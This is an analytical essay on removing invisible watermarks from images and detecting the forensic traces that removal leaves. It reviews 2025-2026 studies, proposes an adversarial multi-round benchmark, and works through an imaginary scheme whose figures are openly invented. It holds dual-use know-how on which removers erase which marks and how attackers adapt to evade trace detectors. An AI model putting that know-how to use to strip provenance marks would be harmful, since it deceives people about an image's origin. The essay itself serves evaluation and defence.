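The published tests cover ordinary edits. Abud and colleagues credit adversarial training for Pixel Seal's partial robustness in WARP, but if they mean the discriminator, the results in the table suggest the opposite. More likely, Pixel Seal is partially robust because Souček and colleagues also distorted the watermarked images during training.

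*Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking* (2026) trains against removal, including regeneration and attacks aimed at the decoder. It reports that training against every type of attack at once makes the decoder less accurate on undamaged images and limits the robustness gained. The first of the two stages in its alternative, AdvMark, mainly adjusts the embedder and retrains the decoder only under certain conditions. This protects accuracy, but an improved embedder helps only images marked after the improvement.

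### Six removers and the traces they leave

Removing a watermark changes the picture, and a steganalyser is a tool for noticing small changes. The remover is then in much the same position as Anna, with a picture that has to pass as ordinary. Goonatilake and Ateniese call this requirement forensic stealth. In their May 2026 study, a removal succeeds only if the same picture meets three conditions:

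- the company's detector no longer finds the mark
- the picture stays close to the marked version, with a score of at most 0.35 on LPIPS, a neural-network measure of visible difference that is 0 for identical pictures
- a detector trained to recognise the remover's output does not flag it

Goonatilake and Ateniese started with 157,984 pictures from five sources, including photographs, art and AI-generated images. Half served as clean examples, and the other half went through a watermark remover. They also applied ten ordinary edits, such as compression and rotation, to 20,000 pictures from each half, so that an edit alone wouldn't indicate whether a picture had gone through the remover. They used this full collection for three removers and smaller collections for the other three. For each remover, they trained a separate ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and kept all versions of a picture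 together in either the training set or the test set.

| Remover | Marks removed | Outputs recognised, 1% false alarms | Outputs recognised, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| CtrlRegen+ | 67% | 99.95% | 99.0% |
| WatermarkAttacker | 1% | 99.8% | 94.6% |
| NFPA | 100% | 99.6% | 93.7% |
| Boundary Leakage | 31% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| Watermarks in the Sand | 100% | 99.1% | 96.2% |

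All the removers except Boundary Leakage work without the company's detector, and their removal rates are for PRC. Boundary Leakage's rate comes from its own developers and is for a different watermark. A single network trained on all six removers recognised 97.6% of the outputs at the 1% rate and 82.4% at 0.1%.

The detectors might have learned something irrelevant, such as file size. For UnMarker, file size alone separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.765. When Goonatilake and Ateniese saved every picture in a format that makes all files equally large, this AUC fell to 0.5, which is chance level, while the network's results didn't change. They also ran clean pictures through lighter, harmless versions of the five removers that use generative models. At a score threshold of 0.5, the detectors flagged between 0.4% and 4% of these pictures. This rules out the simplest shortcut, but the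 detectors might still flag a harmless edit as heavy as the full removal.

As mentioned earlier, only one of 750 outputs from five removers succeeded when each had to meet all three conditions. Under the usual standard, which ignores traces, 317 of the 750 would have counted as successful removals.

None of the five removers was designed to avoid leaving traces, so this result is weak evidence about an attacker who tries to avoid them. Goonatilake and Ateniese therefore altered CtrlRegen+ outputs to fool the trace detector, and 99.97% of the altered pictures fooled it. But a new detector trained on the altered pictures separated them perfectly from clean ones. In three further rounds, the attacker targeted the newest detector and fooled it at most 1.4% of the time. Similarly, XuNet's error fell sharply after retraining in the first round of ADV-EMB. However, Goonatilake and Ateniese's attacker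 never had to fool several past detectors at once, and nobody checked whether the altered pictures had lost their watermarks.

A search that aimed for all three conditions also failed. It removed the mark from 26 of 30 pictures, but the removal was recognisable in all 26. The trace detector did not flag the other four, but they still had their marks.

Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that a remover could leave no traces if it replaced the marked detail with detail drawn from exactly the distribution found in clean pictures, while staying within the quality limit. Nobody knows how to build such a remover for a real image generator.

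### Why Vanishing Watermarks found no obvious traces

Three months earlier, Guo, Kang and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Vanishing Watermarks* that removal left no "obvious consistent artifacts". They tested one attacker who knew nothing about the watermark and another who had its decoder, and said a human viewer could barely tell the altered pictures from the marked ones. The methods used to look for traces in the two studies were very different.

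| | Guo, Kang and colleagues | Goonatilake and Ateniese |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 500 photographs | up to 157,984 pictures from five sources |
| Watermarks | StegaStamp, TrustMark and VINE | mainly PRC |
| Search for traces | no trained detector | a detector trained for each remover |

The results are compatible, because a trained network can find patterns that people can't see. Guo, Kang and colleagues thought that building a trace detector would require knowing the watermark's pattern or the traces it leaves. In the later study, the networks learned the traces from examples, without the watermark's key or pattern.

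*Vanishing Watermarks* reports that 7.4% of StegaStamp's bits were correct after one removal attack and calls this chance level, but guessing would get 50% right. The figure may instead be the share of messages recovered in full.

A trace detector is much less reliable when it is trained to detect several removers or tested on one it wasn't trained on. In *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal*, Evennou and Kijak (2026) trained one network on four removers and two post-hoc watermarks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected between 67% and 99.8% of the outputs, depending on the remover. At 0.1%, the range was 25% to 81%, and it detected fewer than half of the outputs from three of the four removers, although they claim in the abstract state-of-the-art detection at that rate for every remover tested.

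Evennou and Kijak argue that the removers that leave the faintest traces are less of a threat because they often fail to remove the mark. Their results for VideoSeal give this some support, but those for TrustMark don't. The remover with the faintest traces erased TrustMark's mark from 98.1% of pictures, and the network recognised 25.3% of its outputs at the 0.1% rate. If both figures describe the same pictures, at least 72.8% lost the mark without the network recognising them. When they left this remover out of the training set, the AUC for its outputs was only 0.767.

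### Whether a trace proves removal

A trace shows at most that a picture was processed in a certain way. In the forensic-stealth study, WatermarkAttacker removed almost no watermarks, yet the detector recognised nearly all its outputs. Many of the pictures used to train these detectors never had a watermark.

A stronger argument applies to undetectable watermarks. Suppose a program without the key could tell marked pictures from unmarked ones after both had been through the same remover. An outsider could then detect the watermark by running any picture through the remover and then through that program, which contradicts the assumption that the watermark is undetectable. Goonatilake and Ateniese use this argument to justify training on unmarked pictures. It also means that no trace detector without the key could show that a picture put through the remover was ever marked.

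People have innocent reasons to process pictures in ways that destroy watermarks. They crop and resize pictures, which can erase a PRC-style mark, or sharpen them with an AI program. A picture that passes through two AI services may also receive two watermarks. Bulychev and colleagues tested 96 combinations and found that a second watermark reliably suppressed the first.

Suppose that out of a million uploaded pictures, users ran 20,000 through an AI enhancer for innocent reasons and 500 through the same program to remove a watermark. A perfect detector for that program would flag all 20,500, and only 2.4% of them would be deliberate removals. Lowering the false-alarm rate on untouched pictures wouldn't help, because the detector already flags none of them.

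In *RemTraceNet*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested trace detectors on 23 kinds of processing, 12 of which were ordinary changes to the image. With only 100 processed training images for each kind, their network recognised 83% to 88% of the outputs on average at a false-alarm rate of 1%. SiaStegNet, a steganalyser retrained for the task, recognised 69% to 76%, so steganalysts' detectors are a reasonable starting point. But the clean examples did not systematically include ordinary processing, such as recompression by a website. The detectors also did worst on regenerated images whose watermarks came from the generator.

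Recompression can also hide traces of removal. Goonatilake and Ateniese found that moderate JPEG compression cut recognition of the remover they studied most closely from 98% to 28%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. They describe the scores as screening signals, not proof of malicious removal. The company would have stronger evidence if it had kept a copy or fingerprint of the marked original.

### A benchmark built around the remover

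A tester borrowing from steganalysis could run the same prompts on several generators and keep one generator out of all training. Each watermark would have two sets of pictures, one with a single fixed key and one with a new key for every picture. The fixed-key set would count for more if the company uses a fixed key in practice. Marks added after generation should be equally visible. For marks made during generation, where no original exists, people can compare the quality of marked and unmarked collections.

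Testers have to state how many watermarked images the attacker has, how many times the attacker can query the company's detector, what software the attacker has, and how much computing time is available. Describing an attacker as having "no access" can omit important details. The attacker in *MarkNull* (2026), for example, knows nothing about the watermark and can't query its detector, but has full access to a public generator similar to the company's. Computing time matters because, according to *Low-Compute Watermark Removal via Dual-Domain Natural Projection*, no existing method combined a high removal rate with little distortion and little computation.

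The contest would then run in rounds:

1. The company marks a collection of pictures and the tester freezes it as the archive. Existing removers set the starting score, along with plain random noise of the same size. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (2025) uses noise as a baseline in this way, since a clever remover ought to do better.
2. Attackers build new removers within their stated resources. All the removers, old and new, go into the pool.
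3. The company updates its detector, sets a new threshold on clean pictures, and faces the whole pool again with the archive unchanged.
4. Attackers adapt to the new detector.
5. The company may now change its embedder as well, but the new marks go only into new pictures. The tester scores these separately from the archive.

After each attack, the tester trains new detectors on the removers' outputs to find traces of watermark removal. The clean examples should include images that were heavily processed for innocent reasons, and the test should include at least one remover not used in training. In the last round, an independent team attacks with methods that the company hasn't seen.

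Detectability, robustness and security need separate scores. The detectability score is the lowest $P_E$ achieved by any of several newly trained steganalysers. Robustness has two separate figures, the share of marks that survive ordinary edits and the share that survive the pool of removers at each level of access. Security measures how well an outsider can forge or read marks after seeing a given number of marked pictures. *Removal Attack and Defense* also sets separate contests for recognising and removing marks, even when the attacker sees many outputs made with the same key. Averaging the scores could hide a serious weakness, since training for robustness made forgery easier in experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

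### An invented scheme in the benchmark

Suppose a company enters Harbour, an imaginary seed-based watermark with one permanent key. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Harbour looks almost undetectable when every picture has a new key, since the best steganalyser then has a $P_E$ of 48%, but $P_E$ drops to 11% with the permanent key that Harbour uses. After ordinary edits, the company's detector finds 97% of the marks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The next table shows how many it finds after the most effective removal method available to an attacker who can't query the detector.

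| Stage | Archive | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Existing removers | 88% | |
| Attackers adapt | 41% | |
| Company updates its detector | 58% | |
| Attackers adapt again | 46% | |
| Company updates its embedder | 46% | 79% |
| Attackers adapt a third time | 44% | 63% |

The new embedder helps, but the company shouldn't advertise the 79% figure, because it was measured against removers that hadn't been trained on the new marks. The relevant figure for pictures already in circulation is 44%.

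Trace detectors can catch some of the pictures whose watermark has been erased. The most effective remover erases the watermark from 56% of the archive. If a trace detector trained on that remover catches 90% of these pictures, 5.6% of the archive escapes both checks. If the detector has not trained on the remover and catches only half, 28% escapes. The same detector flags 30% of the pictures that people have innocently sharpened with AI, so the company decides to use it only to choose pictures for human review.

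A forger's success rate rises from 4% with one marked picture to 65% with 1,000. Harbour therefore needs better key management before anyone relies on it to identify a picture's source, however well its marks survive.

### Weak attackers, high costs and the risk of misuse

A high survival score may only mean that the attackers were weak, just as a high $P_E$ in steganalysis may only mean that the detectors were weak. The tester can at least check the attackers' competence by including a watermark known to be fragile, such as DWTDCT. If the attackers can't remove it, their failure against other marks means little. Open contests also help, because they attract people who are better at removal than the benchmark's designers. The winning entry in *Erasing the Invisible*, described in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025),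 removed 95.7% of the marks. Every score should be reported with its date and the attackers' resources, because a better remover may appear soon afterward.

Computing time is a more practical problem. Backpack is too slow for most large collections, and Goonatilake and Ateniese had to test their slowest remover on a smaller collection. Trace detectors need much less computation. In the RemTraceNet experiments, doubling the training set from 100 to 200 processed images per method raised recognition by at most 4.3 percentage points, so small sets may be enough for screening. A benchmark could try all the watermarks against fast removers first and keep the full contest for those that survive. It shouldn't save time by skipping the retraining, because the old trace detector missed nearly every altered CtrlRegen+ picture that the retrained one caught.

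Publishing the benchmark could also help people remove watermarks. Unlike most software flaws, a weak watermark can't be fixed in pictures that are already public. If testers find a new weakness in a watermark that is in use, they should report it privately to the company, so it can at least improve its detector and change the marks it adds from then on. The public version can include what access the attackers had and how often they succeeded without releasing the adapted removers, and outside teams can submit their pictures to a server that limits the number of answers it gives. Evennou and Kijak recommend similar limits for trace detectors, since an attacker with unlimited answers could learn to evade them.

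Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking a score, because they can't repeat the test. Publishing adds little risk when the watermark is open and anyone can already download removers for it. In those cases, testers can publish the pictures, code and results, and withhold only the keys and any stronger removers that the contest produces.
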